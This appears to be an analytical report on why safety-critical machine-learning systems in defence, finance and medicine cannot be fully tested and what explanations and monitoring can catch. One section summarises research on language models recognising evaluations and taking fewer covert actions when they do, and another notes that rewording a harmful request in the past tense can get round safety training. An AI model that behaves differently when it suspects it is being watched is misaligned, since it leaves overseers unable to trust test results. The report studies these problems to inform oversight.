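# Explanations in the safety monitoring of machine-learning systems that cannot be fully tested: defence, finance and medicine

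## The argument for explanations, and its terms

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. A fitting procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match past examples. The largest models have billions of these numbers, and nobody can simply read off the rule a large model follows. Armed forces, banks and hospitals use such models in decisions where a mistake can kill or ruin people, and for some of these systems no advance testing can rule out a serious failure. Researchers and regulators therefore often argue that the people who use and monitor such a system should get explanations of what it does, so that they can catch what the tests missed.

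In medicine, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) studies a system that supports decisions about weaning patients off mechanical ventilators. In finance, a typical case is the credit-underwriting model, which uses an applicant's income, credit history and other facts to recommend granting or refusing a loan. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, returns to this case repeatedly. The military example is the autonomous weapon, officially defined in the US as a weapon that, after activation, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, even if an operator could still override it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon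 systems*, 2023). The definition does not mention machine learning, but the relevant weapons here are those that use a machine-learning model to recognise their targets.

### Testing, validation and monitoring

Testing means running a model on cases and comparing what it does with what it should do. For the underwriting model, developers might hold back some old loans when fitting the model, then count how often it correctly predicts whether a loan went bad. Validation is broader. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, uses an international definition, by which validation confirms with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A model can do well on the held-back loans and still be unsuitable for a new kind of borrower.

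Safety engineers also speak of verification, which checks a system against its written requirements. With machine learning, those requirements may not exist. For example, no one has written a complete rule for when a patient is ready to breathe unaided. Developers therefore tend to measure the model against human performance, but Jia and colleagues point out that this standard is inconsistent, because clinicians differ from one another and from themselves over time, and may disagree about the best treatment. The terminology is also unsettled. When NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August, it was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

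Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring as any measurement of a system in at least partial operation, and they sort it into six kinds. These include checks on whether the system still does its job, on its interactions with users, and on security, legal compliance and effects on society. Among the failures that monitoring looks for, explanations might help to catch those in how the system does its job and in how people handle its output. They argue that monitoring has to supplement earlier tests because most tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. Many systems also give different outputs for the same input, and researchers have found some models that can detect when someone is evaluating them.

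Operators and monitors have different roles. An operator, such as a doctor at the bedside, a loan officer or a soldier supervising a weapon, acts on a system's output in a single case. A monitor checks the system over many cases and can have it limited, corrected or stopped. A bank's model-risk team is a monitor, and so is a second program that scans the first one's outputs. NIST groups operating and monitoring as one family of tasks, which is reasonable for an organisation chart, but operators and monitors can know different things. The doctor has one patient and perhaps a few minutes, and cannot tell from one recommendation whether the model errs on patients of this sort. The model-risk team can look for patterns across thousands of cases, but usually only after the decisions have been made. The doctor would want to know why the model gave this output, while the team would want to know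 how the model behaves in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a similar division, with general accounts mattering more to developers, validators and regulators, and accounts of single outputs mattering more to the customers affected by them.

### Incompleteness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for explanations from a model comes from incompleteness in how people have formulated the problem. Developers want several things from a system but can express only some of them as quantities to optimise and measure. Accuracy is easy to express this way, but safety and fairness often are not, because nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. When people cannot measure a criterion, they instead read the system's reasoning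 and judge whether it is sound.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty with the example of tracking a missile. A system that combines several sensors may be uncertain where the missile is, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it. They cannot do the same for incompleteness. Suppose a target-recognition model gives a vehicle a 90 per cent chance of being a tank. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten vehicles with that score in the test data are tanks. The figure does not account for a kind of vehicle that was missing from the data, or for a restriction on firing near hospitals that nobody encoded.

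Their case for explanations in safety follows from this. For complex tasks, they write, the whole system is "almost never completely testable". Nobody can list every scenario in which it might fail, and it may be infeasible to run every possible input. People may also not recognise every bad output. Faster computers make it easier to test more inputs, but they don't help a tester recognise bad outputs. The paper gives a related example of a clinical system whose makers optimise it for cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Such a system could pass every test of cholesterol control and still fail patients who don't stick to the treatment.

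Later writers have repeated the claim with little change. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models, cites the same incompleteness and says it is nearly impossible to test a model fully in the setting where it will be used. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, raises a similar worry. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), running a model on huge numbers of examples is a poor way to estimate rare failures or predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and it can fail to reveal that a model gives its answers for an unexpected reason. However, the paper leaves open whether every model works in a way people could understand, and it looks for a third approach besides interpretability and formal proof.

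Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated the problem so well in real use that they trust the system despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A failure in collision avoidance could kill everyone on board two aircraft, so on their view the risk of grave harm creates a need for explanation only when there is no long record of validated use. It seems to follow that the need can lapse as the record grows, so long as conditions stay much the same.

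The paper offers an argument and a research programme, but no experiment showing that explanations expose gaps. It presents explanations as only one way to make the effects of incompleteness visible. The fallback works only if the explanation is true of the model and somebody can tell good reasoning from bad.

### Four premises

Spelled out so that evidence can bear on each part, the argument for explanations runs as follows.

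1. No one can test some systems well enough before use to rule out serious failure.
2. Watching outputs and outcomes finds some failures too late or never.
3. Available explanations are true enough of the model to expose its faults.
4. People who receive these explanations catch more failures under working conditions.

So operators and monitors of such systems need explanations.

Incomplete testing is, by itself, only a reason to monitor a system closely. A bank can monitor its underwriting model by counting defaults, without knowing how the model works. Explanations are useful when the count comes too late, since a loan can take years to go bad, or when it misses the fault, as it may when the model refuses applicants who would have repaid. But an explanation that misdescribes the model can reassure people about a failing system, and an accurate one doesn't help if the loan officer has no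 time to read it.

Making an explanation more accurate also tends to make it harder to understand. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) proposes judging an explanation both by whether people can follow it and by how accurately it describes the system. A list of every calculation in a neural network would be perfectly accurate but useless to almost everyone. The same paper calls it unethical to raise trust with a simplified account whose limits the users cannot understand. The premises about truth and usefulness must hold for the same explanation. If one study shows that an explanation is accurate and another shows that a different, simpler one helps people, the two studies together do not justify using either explanation.

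The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. This supports the premise about testing. But the report also says that techniques for explaining a model's internal workings require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when people use them incorrectly, which counts against the premise that explanations are true enough. Both problems arise from the complexity of the models, so explanations may be hardest to get for the systems where people most want them.

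"Need" is also a strong word, because explanations take time. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe this about people in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession asks this of new doctors but not of experienced ones. A hospital or bank might get the same protection with less effort by using a simpler model, narrowing its use, or not deploying the system. Jia and colleagues themselves stop short of the strong conclusion. In the ventilator case, they find explanations valuable as safety evidence but not sufficient to assure safety. Their study mostly concerns developers who check whether a model relies on sensible clinical factors, which is a different question from whether explanations help a doctor at the bedside catch more errors.

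People also want explanations so that they can hold someone to account. This reason can be separate from safety, and the four premises cover only catching failures. Under strict product liability in the United States, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a poor design regardless of why it chose that design, so the law can assign responsibility without an explanation. An applicant rejected by a bank may deserve reasons even if giving them never uncovers a faulty model.

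### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

Official documents use "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite senses. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how its inner workings arrived there. NIST uses explainability for the "how" and interpretability for the "why", including what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. NIST had defended the separation in an earlier report, NIST (2021), with findings from experimental psychology about how people interpret and comprehend information. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not separate the two terms, and define interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present in terms a human can understand. The difference could matter in practice. A bank that can list the main factors behind a refusal has gone some way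 towards explainability as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define it, but may have done little towards it as NIST defines it.

In this report, an explanation is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a short decision tree. For more complex models, people rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the fact. A common type assigns each input, such as income or credit history, a share of the result. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did.

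### Why defence, finance and medicine are hard cases

Neither of Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemptions is easy to claim in these fields. The harm from failure is grave, and the conditions that matter most are often rare or impossible to rehearse, so evidence of reliability builds slowly. Somebody also has to answer for each decision. A doctor who takes a patient off a ventilator too early cannot pass the responsibility to the software. The software may be least reliable for patients with unusual combinations of illness, because the data contain few examples of them.

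An underwriting model may face its hardest conditions in a recession unlike any in its data, when its errors would affect many borrowers at once. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. It also says it is sound practice for a bank to specify which individuals are responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, international standards for the models used to set banks' capital make the board and senior management responsible for understanding the limits of the models' outputs.

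War adds an opponent who studies the system and changes tactics to defeat it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, the accountable human act is authorising force before the weapon is deployed. If so, an explanation of why the weapon chose a particular target could reach the commander only after the strike, so the commander would need a reliable general account of its behaviour beforehand. Testing is supposed to supply much of that account, but the Pentagon now asks less of it. An earlier text of the directive said that testing and training would "ensure" that such weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 text says that they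 will "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described as a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since an adaptive enemy can always produce a situation that was not in the test plan.

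## Why some systems cannot be fully tested

The surest way to test a program is to run it on every possible input and check each answer. This is practical for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which engineers used on a control algorithm already in service. The rig ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Ashmore estimated that a 32-core machine could, within a day, test every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so the program has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and at that rate the 32 cores would test them all in less than four hours.

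Each further 8-bit input multiplies the work by 256. A fourth integer would lengthen the test to 39 days, and a fifth to 27 years. A photograph contains thousands or millions of such numbers. Even an image of 8 by 8 pixels in pure black and white has 2⁶⁴ versions, which would take the same machine 57 million years to test. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, big enough for one handwritten digit, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ versions, and no conceivable computer could test them all.

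These counts exaggerate the difficulty, since nearly all of those pictures are speckle that no camera would produce. Testers could also skip most of the rest if a model that is right about two similar images were always right about the images in between. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says that safety depends on assuming this smoothness and that some machine-learning algorithms have inherent difficulty providing it. Testers cannot try every image or safely assume that the model is right about the ones they skip, so they have to reason from a sample.

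### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and testers run n independent cases drawn at random from the conditions of real use. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get 95 per cent confidence, testers find the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a system completes n trials without failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.61, which is why Ashmore gives 4.61 million as the number of passed tests needed to claim one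 failure in a million.

For systems that run continuously, each hour of operation counts as a trial. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10⁹ hours takes three billion hours without failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli made this case about ordinary software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

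Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program that at first failed on 98 per cent of inputs failed on fewer than one in a thousand after six fixes. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures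 were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate. After seeing it run for t hours without failure, that person should put its chance of surviving another s hours at t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test, such as knowledge of how engineers designed the system.

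A machine-learning component on its own often falls so far short of a safety standard that no long test is needed to show it. The National Academies compare the common safety-critical standard, an error rate of one in a billion, with the best image classifier on a standard benchmark at the end of 2024, which was wrong three times in a hundred. They suggest surrounding such a component with safeguards, such as radar and laser sensors that work when the camera fails. That is sensible, but it has the same problem as the voting programs. Heavy snow could blind a camera and a laser at the same moment, so the claim that they rarely fail together needs its own evidence.

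Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system gets one input a day and testers can run and check each in a tenth of a second, they could reach even the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. A model that advises on loans or ventilators is closer to this than to flight control, and a large bank may have 30,000 old loans on file, so the number of tests needed doesn't by itself make these systems untestable. But machine learning casts doubt on each condition that the 3/n bound requires: somebody recognises every failure, the trials are independent and come from the conditions of real use, and the system behaves in use as it did in the test.

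### No written standard to check against

Ashmore's rig checked every answer against a formal specification, a mathematical description of what the program should do. Without this checking, each core could run about a million cases a second instead of 320.

According to the National Academies, a machine-learning model's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. It is also impossible to define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car, so testers compare the model's outputs with labels that people have supplied. If those labels are wrong, a model can pass the test even though its answers are wrong. When clinicians disagree, as in the ventilator case, there may be no agreed answer to use as a label.

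Even with correct labels, a test can miss a model that is right for a bad reason. The Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the test data but has no sound connection to the task. If the test photographs also show bears in snow, the system will score very well. The Academies want engineers to have explanations that show which parts of an image drove the result, but they also suggest changing the background to see whether the answer changes. The second check doesn't require an explanation, but someone has to suspect the background first.

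### Use that differs from the test

Models often get a low average error by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A model that errs on 1 per cent of common cases and 20 per cent of rare ones has an overall error of about 2 per cent if 5 per cent of the test cases are rare. At a hospital where half the patients are of the rare sort, the same model's error rises above 10 per cent. The National Academies say this happens frequently when a medical-imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. A hospital that knows its own patient mix can test for this, but it has to rely on drift detection for changes after deployment.

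Testers cannot sample some differences in advance. A road vehicle, for example, will eventually meet an object unlike anything in its data. Engineers can add a novelty detector meant to raise an alarm in such cases, and test it on unusual objects kept out of the training data. But the result is meaningful only if those objects resemble the new ones the vehicle will meet, and the Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. They consider the problem less severe for mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and are taken by a controlled procedure, so testers can sample by age and other known factors.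 For video of an open environment, they consider such sampling futile unless the makers severely restrict where the system may operate.

Language models may also be tested in one form and used in another. Developers may test a model with multiple-choice questions and then deploy it as an agent, which takes actions through software tools over many steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that the size of the gap in one format does not predict its size in another. A hospital or bank would therefore have to test the whole system it plans to use.

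Wars and financial crises are harder still to test for, because their cases are not independent. A bank with records of 30,000 loans from ten calm years may not have a single test of how its model behaves in a recession. When a recession does come, it hits thousands of borrowers together, so the bank still learns about only one recession. Armed forces also lack relevant cases. They can use exercises and simulations, but then they also have to show that the simulation is like a real war. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for testing of "emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts. Testers can look for such behaviour, but it is hard to list completely because nobody designed it.

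### Opponents who choose the inputs

Random sampling measures how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, whereas an opponent looks for inputs that cause failures. If a target-recognition model fails on one image in a billion, a random test will almost certainly miss the fault, but an enemy who finds it can paint the pattern that triggers it on every vehicle. The failure rate then depends on how hard the fault is to find, which the 3/n bound doesn't measure.

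Such faults are common in image models. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers, and according to the National Academies, the best models on a well-established benchmark of deliberate attacks had not got much beyond 70 per cent accuracy. Language models have similar weaknesses that need little expertise to exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. Testers should hire people to attack a system, but a failed attack shows only that those attackers, with their time and methods, didn't find a way in.

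### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even without an opponent or a change in the task, developers may be unable to tell from a good test score which of many possible models they have produced. A training process is underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-back data. The scores give no basis for choosing among these models, so the process returns an arbitrary one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the problem to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

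To find out whether this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same data and design, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The models scored alike on the ordinary test. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses. Some compared results across groups of people or types of case, some used data that differed in a known way from the training data, and others altered a single input to see if the output changed when it shouldn't. The models performed differently on the stress tests in every application studied, including medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

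Unlike a plain fault in the data, underspecification can give one model a weakness that another lacks, even when the two differ only in their random seed. In one example of a data fault, a skin-cancer model came to rely on the ink that dermatologists often draw around lesions that worry them. Ink did predict cancer in its data, so any model fitted to those data for accuracy alone would probably rely on it too. With underspecification, test results for one trained model don't carry over to the next model from the same process. A bank that retrains its underwriting model every quarter, and repeats only the usual accuracy test, could introduce a new weakness without any sign of it in the score.

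In the same study, models that did well in stress tests did not necessarily score worse on the ordinary test. Developers can therefore train several models and keep the best, though they can compare them only on the weaknesses they thought to test.

### Language models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system treats a test like any other case. An image classifier does, as far as anyone knows, but a language model may not. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them closed questions about where each record came from. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the Anthropic,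 OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family, which suggests that the ability is growing.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. Evidence that some models do comes from the reasoning they write before they answer. Li and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published account of the model's tests. The share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Li and colleagues treat such figures as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

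Whether recognition changes behaviour is more contested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how models comply with requests when they appear to be observed and when they do not. Only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that written mentions of testing had little effect on what models did. These results can all be true, since the models and the behaviour in question differ. But a tester doesn't know in advance whether a new model will act differently when it recognises a test.

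*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a million tests without a failure reveal little about how often it will fail in use.

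### Drugs and doctors are incompletely tested too

One might reply that this problem is not unique to machine learning. By the 3/n bound, a drug trial in which 3,000 patients take the drug without a fatal reaction shows only that such reactions affect fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Similarly, 300 supervised operations without a disaster show only that a surgeon's disaster rate is below about one in 100. Society still allows both the drug and the surgeon, monitors the results and withdraws permission if they are bad. It doesn't always require explanations either. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

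This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an untestable system must never be used. But accepting it means accepting that testing is incomplete, which is the whole premise.

Incomplete testing is also more worrying for a model than for a drug or a surgeon. Every properly made batch of a drug has the same active ingredient as the batch in the trial, but a retrained model may differ from its predecessor in ways that its score does not reflect. A fault in a model recurs in every hospital that uses it, while a surgeon's blind spot endangers only that surgeon's patients. People have also had far longer to learn how other people make mistakes than how models do. The National Academies observe that medical-imaging models commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, whereas the usual practice for safety-critical systems is to demonstrate safety before deployment, without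 relying on a person to intervene. They want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use. If nobody can test a system to the required level, meeting that demand can mean delaying the system or using it more narrowly.

### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification is a more direct challenge to the premise, because it doesn't rely on samples. An engineer states a property in mathematical terms and proves that it holds for every input in a defined set. For an image classifier, the property might be that changing a given picture by less than some fixed amount never alters its label. For an underwriting model, it might be that a higher income, all else equal, never lowers an applicant's score. A successful proof covers more inputs than any machine could test individually, and the 3/n bound no longer applies.

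These systems are hard to test partly because they are so large. Some of the more precise methods split a problem into cases, and the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the splitting. The National Academies reported that, as of the end of 2024, researchers were still comparing these methods on small sets of images, and that the methods were orders of magnitude short of the scale of the vision models in use. They judged that existing methods could not scale up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the very large models that include language models.

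Better methods may overcome the problem of size, but engineers must still specify the property to prove, and this seems to be the more lasting obstacle. A proof that small changes to pixels don't change the label does not cover fog, which changes the whole picture, or show that the label was right. The Academies describe one promising response, in which a second model learns how changes in the weather affect an image and engineers then prove that the classifier withstands those changes. The value of that proof depends on how accurately the second model imitates the weather's effects, which must also be tested.

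Verification can rule out particular failures. The underwriting model's treatment of income is a simple property, which a bank can verify conclusively if the model is small enough. Ashmore makes a similar suggestion for programs that shut equipment down in an emergency. There may be only a few million inputs that should trigger a shutdown, so engineers can test them all, even when the full range of inputs is far too large to test. Engineers can also put a simple, checked program around a complicated model, for instance to block any ventilator setting outside fixed limits. None of these measures requires an explanation of the model, but they cannot catch failures that nobody can state as a rule, such as advice to wean a particular patient off the ventilator a day too early when all the settings are within the limits.

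### What "untestable" means

Here, a system is untestable if no test possible with the available resources would justify a given claim about its failures in a given setting. Anyone who calls a system untestable therefore has to specify the claim, the setting and the resources. The claim states a type of failure, a maximum rate and a level of confidence. The setting consists of the cases, users and opponents that the system will meet. The resources include money, time, relevant cases and people able to judge the outputs.

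Suppose a hospital uses a model to help wean 200 patients a year from ventilators, and its doctors can always tell afterwards whether the model gave dangerous advice. To show that this happens less than once in 100 patients, the hospital needs 300 cases without dangerous advice, which takes 18 months. To show that it happens less than once in 10,000, it needs 150 years of such cases. The hospital can therefore test the model for the first claim but not the second. If 150 such hospitals pooled their patients, they could test the stricter claim in a year, but the result would be an average across all their patients, and a hospital with unusual patients could still have a much higher rate.

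Untestability is also a matter of degree. A hospital that has tested a model on 3,000 cases without a failure has shown that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, though not that it is below one in 10,000. That may be enough if a doctor reviews the model's advice. Other claims cannot be tested on any budget, because armies and banks cannot sample events that have not happened yet, such as the next recession or the use of tactics that the next enemy will invent.

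Many systems in defence, finance and medicine therefore cannot be fully tested for the claims that people most want to make about them. This is not true of machine learning in general, so anyone who relies on the premise should say which claim cannot be tested. The evidence can also grow after deployment, because each patient treated with a model's advice is another trial. That trial counts towards the bound as long as conditions stay the same, nobody retrains the model, and somebody finds out whether the advice was right.

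## What monitoring can find without explanations

A bank that cannot fully test its underwriting model can still monitor it in use, and most monitoring methods do not require explanations of the model's decisions. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, point out that such monitoring needs only the inputs and outputs, or even a few summary figures, so it suits systems that run largely on their own and at high volume. It can also detect many small disparities in loan decisions that a person reading explanations one at a time might miss. Doshi-Velez also co-wrote the paper that derived the need for explanations from incompleteness. The two positions are compatible, because the second premise claims only that monitoring without explanations finds some failures too late or never. Whether that is true depends on what each method measures, who acts on the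 result and how fast.

### Changes in inputs and outputs

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes. Changes in the inputs are the quickest to measure. A bank knows each applicant's income on the day of the application, so it can compare this month's applicants with the development data long before anyone repays or defaults. Banks usually do this with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts applicants into bins, such as low, middle and high income, and computes

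PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of applicants in a bin, taken from the development data, a is the actual share now, and the sum runs over all bins. Because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, no term can be negative, and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

Suppose the shares of low, middle and high incomes were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the development data and are now 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The low bin contributes 0.1 × ln(1.5), or about 0.04. The middle bin contributes nothing and the high bin contributes another 0.04, so the total is about 0.08. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The bank therefore gets no alarm, although the share of low-income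 applicants has grown by half.

The thresholds are rules of thumb that ignore the sample size and the number of bins. Formal statistical tests account for sample size, but in large samples they can flag trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 clients goes from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 per cent, although few bankers would care about such a small change. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a change. If a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone, every applicant will have one more enquiry on file and may look riskier without being riskier. The bank's model team therefore has to investigate before it rebuilds or withdraws the model, and the investigation can take weeks even if the team computes the index every month.

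A serious fault can leave the index at zero. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers in the original shares, and its model predicts default rates of 10 per cent for low incomes, 4 per cent for middle incomes and 1 per cent for high incomes, or 430 defaults in total. Interest rates then rise, and the actual default rate in the middle group doubles to 8 per cent. The bank will have 630 defaults, but nobody has changed bins, so the index for income is zero. The index for the model's scores is also zero, because the model still gives the same people the same scores. Nor will the index detect a fault that the model has had since its development, because it only compares new applicants with old ones.

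Images have no natural bins, so analysts compress each one into a short list of numbers and test whether recent lists differ from earlier ones. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tried this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), using 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario and a model that detects 14 conditions. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's average accuracy hardly changed. A test that combined the compressed images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data, though with a delay. These results don't show whether patients were in danger. The model may have continued to find the 14 conditions correctly, but an accuracy score based on those conditions would not count a failure to recognise a new disease.

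The test's sensitivity was also uneven. It detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30 per cent, and the researchers could not say why. It never detected a rise in the share of men with batches of 500 images, and with batches of 4,000 it needed a rise of 40 per cent. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

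Simpler signals may work better than explanations. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months and found that all four got worse, although nobody had altered the models. In the system that predicts whether a ward patient will deteriorate, the decline was associated with missing inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran. Its link with changes in patient demographics was too weak to distinguish from chance. Technical staff can count missing inputs the same day, without knowing what happened to any patient. The study covers only four systems and shows an association rather than a cause, but the check takes so little effort that a hospital hardly needs stronger evidence to adopt it. Some teams also track how much weight a model gives to each input over time, though that requires an explanation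 method.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Unlike drift statistics, which describe batches of cases, out-of-distribution detection checks each case as it arrives, which makes it useful to an operator. A typical detector scores how unusual each input is, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training examples. If the score passes a threshold, the system can decline to answer, slow down or hand the case to a person within a fraction of a second. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, say that engineers should decide on these responses before deployment. Engineers also have to choose the threshold. If it flags 1 per cent of ordinary cases, a hospital that runs 10,000 predictions a day will get 100 false alarms, and its staff may start to ignore them.

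Hodge and colleagues use a car that reads European traffic signs to illustrate what can go wrong. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions for which engineers designed the car. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that was in the data, because the engineers chose training settings that gave the best overall score. A detector that measures distance from the training data could catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. It would probably miss the third sign, which is not unusual.

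The detector misses shortcuts in the same way. A photo of a harmless mole that a dermatologist has circled in ink looks much like the images used to train the skin-cancer model described earlier, so the detector would raise no alarm even if the model called the mole cancer because of the ink.

### Hard limits and incident reports

A simple program can enforce a hard limit immediately, as with the fixed bounds on ventilator settings. The limit can also apply to a running total, as with the circuit breakers in banks that halt a trading system after a given loss. Stopping also has to be safe. A trading system can just stop sending orders, but a ventilator has to keep running, so its shut-off must return it to a known setting and call a nurse. Developers can also build a limit into the model itself, for example by bounding how far a given change in an input can move the output. Kim and Doshi-Velez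 warn that such guarantees may make a model less accurate overall. Limits stop extreme outputs and sudden losses, but they don't stop a model from wrongly refusing 500 good borrowers over a year, one or two a day.

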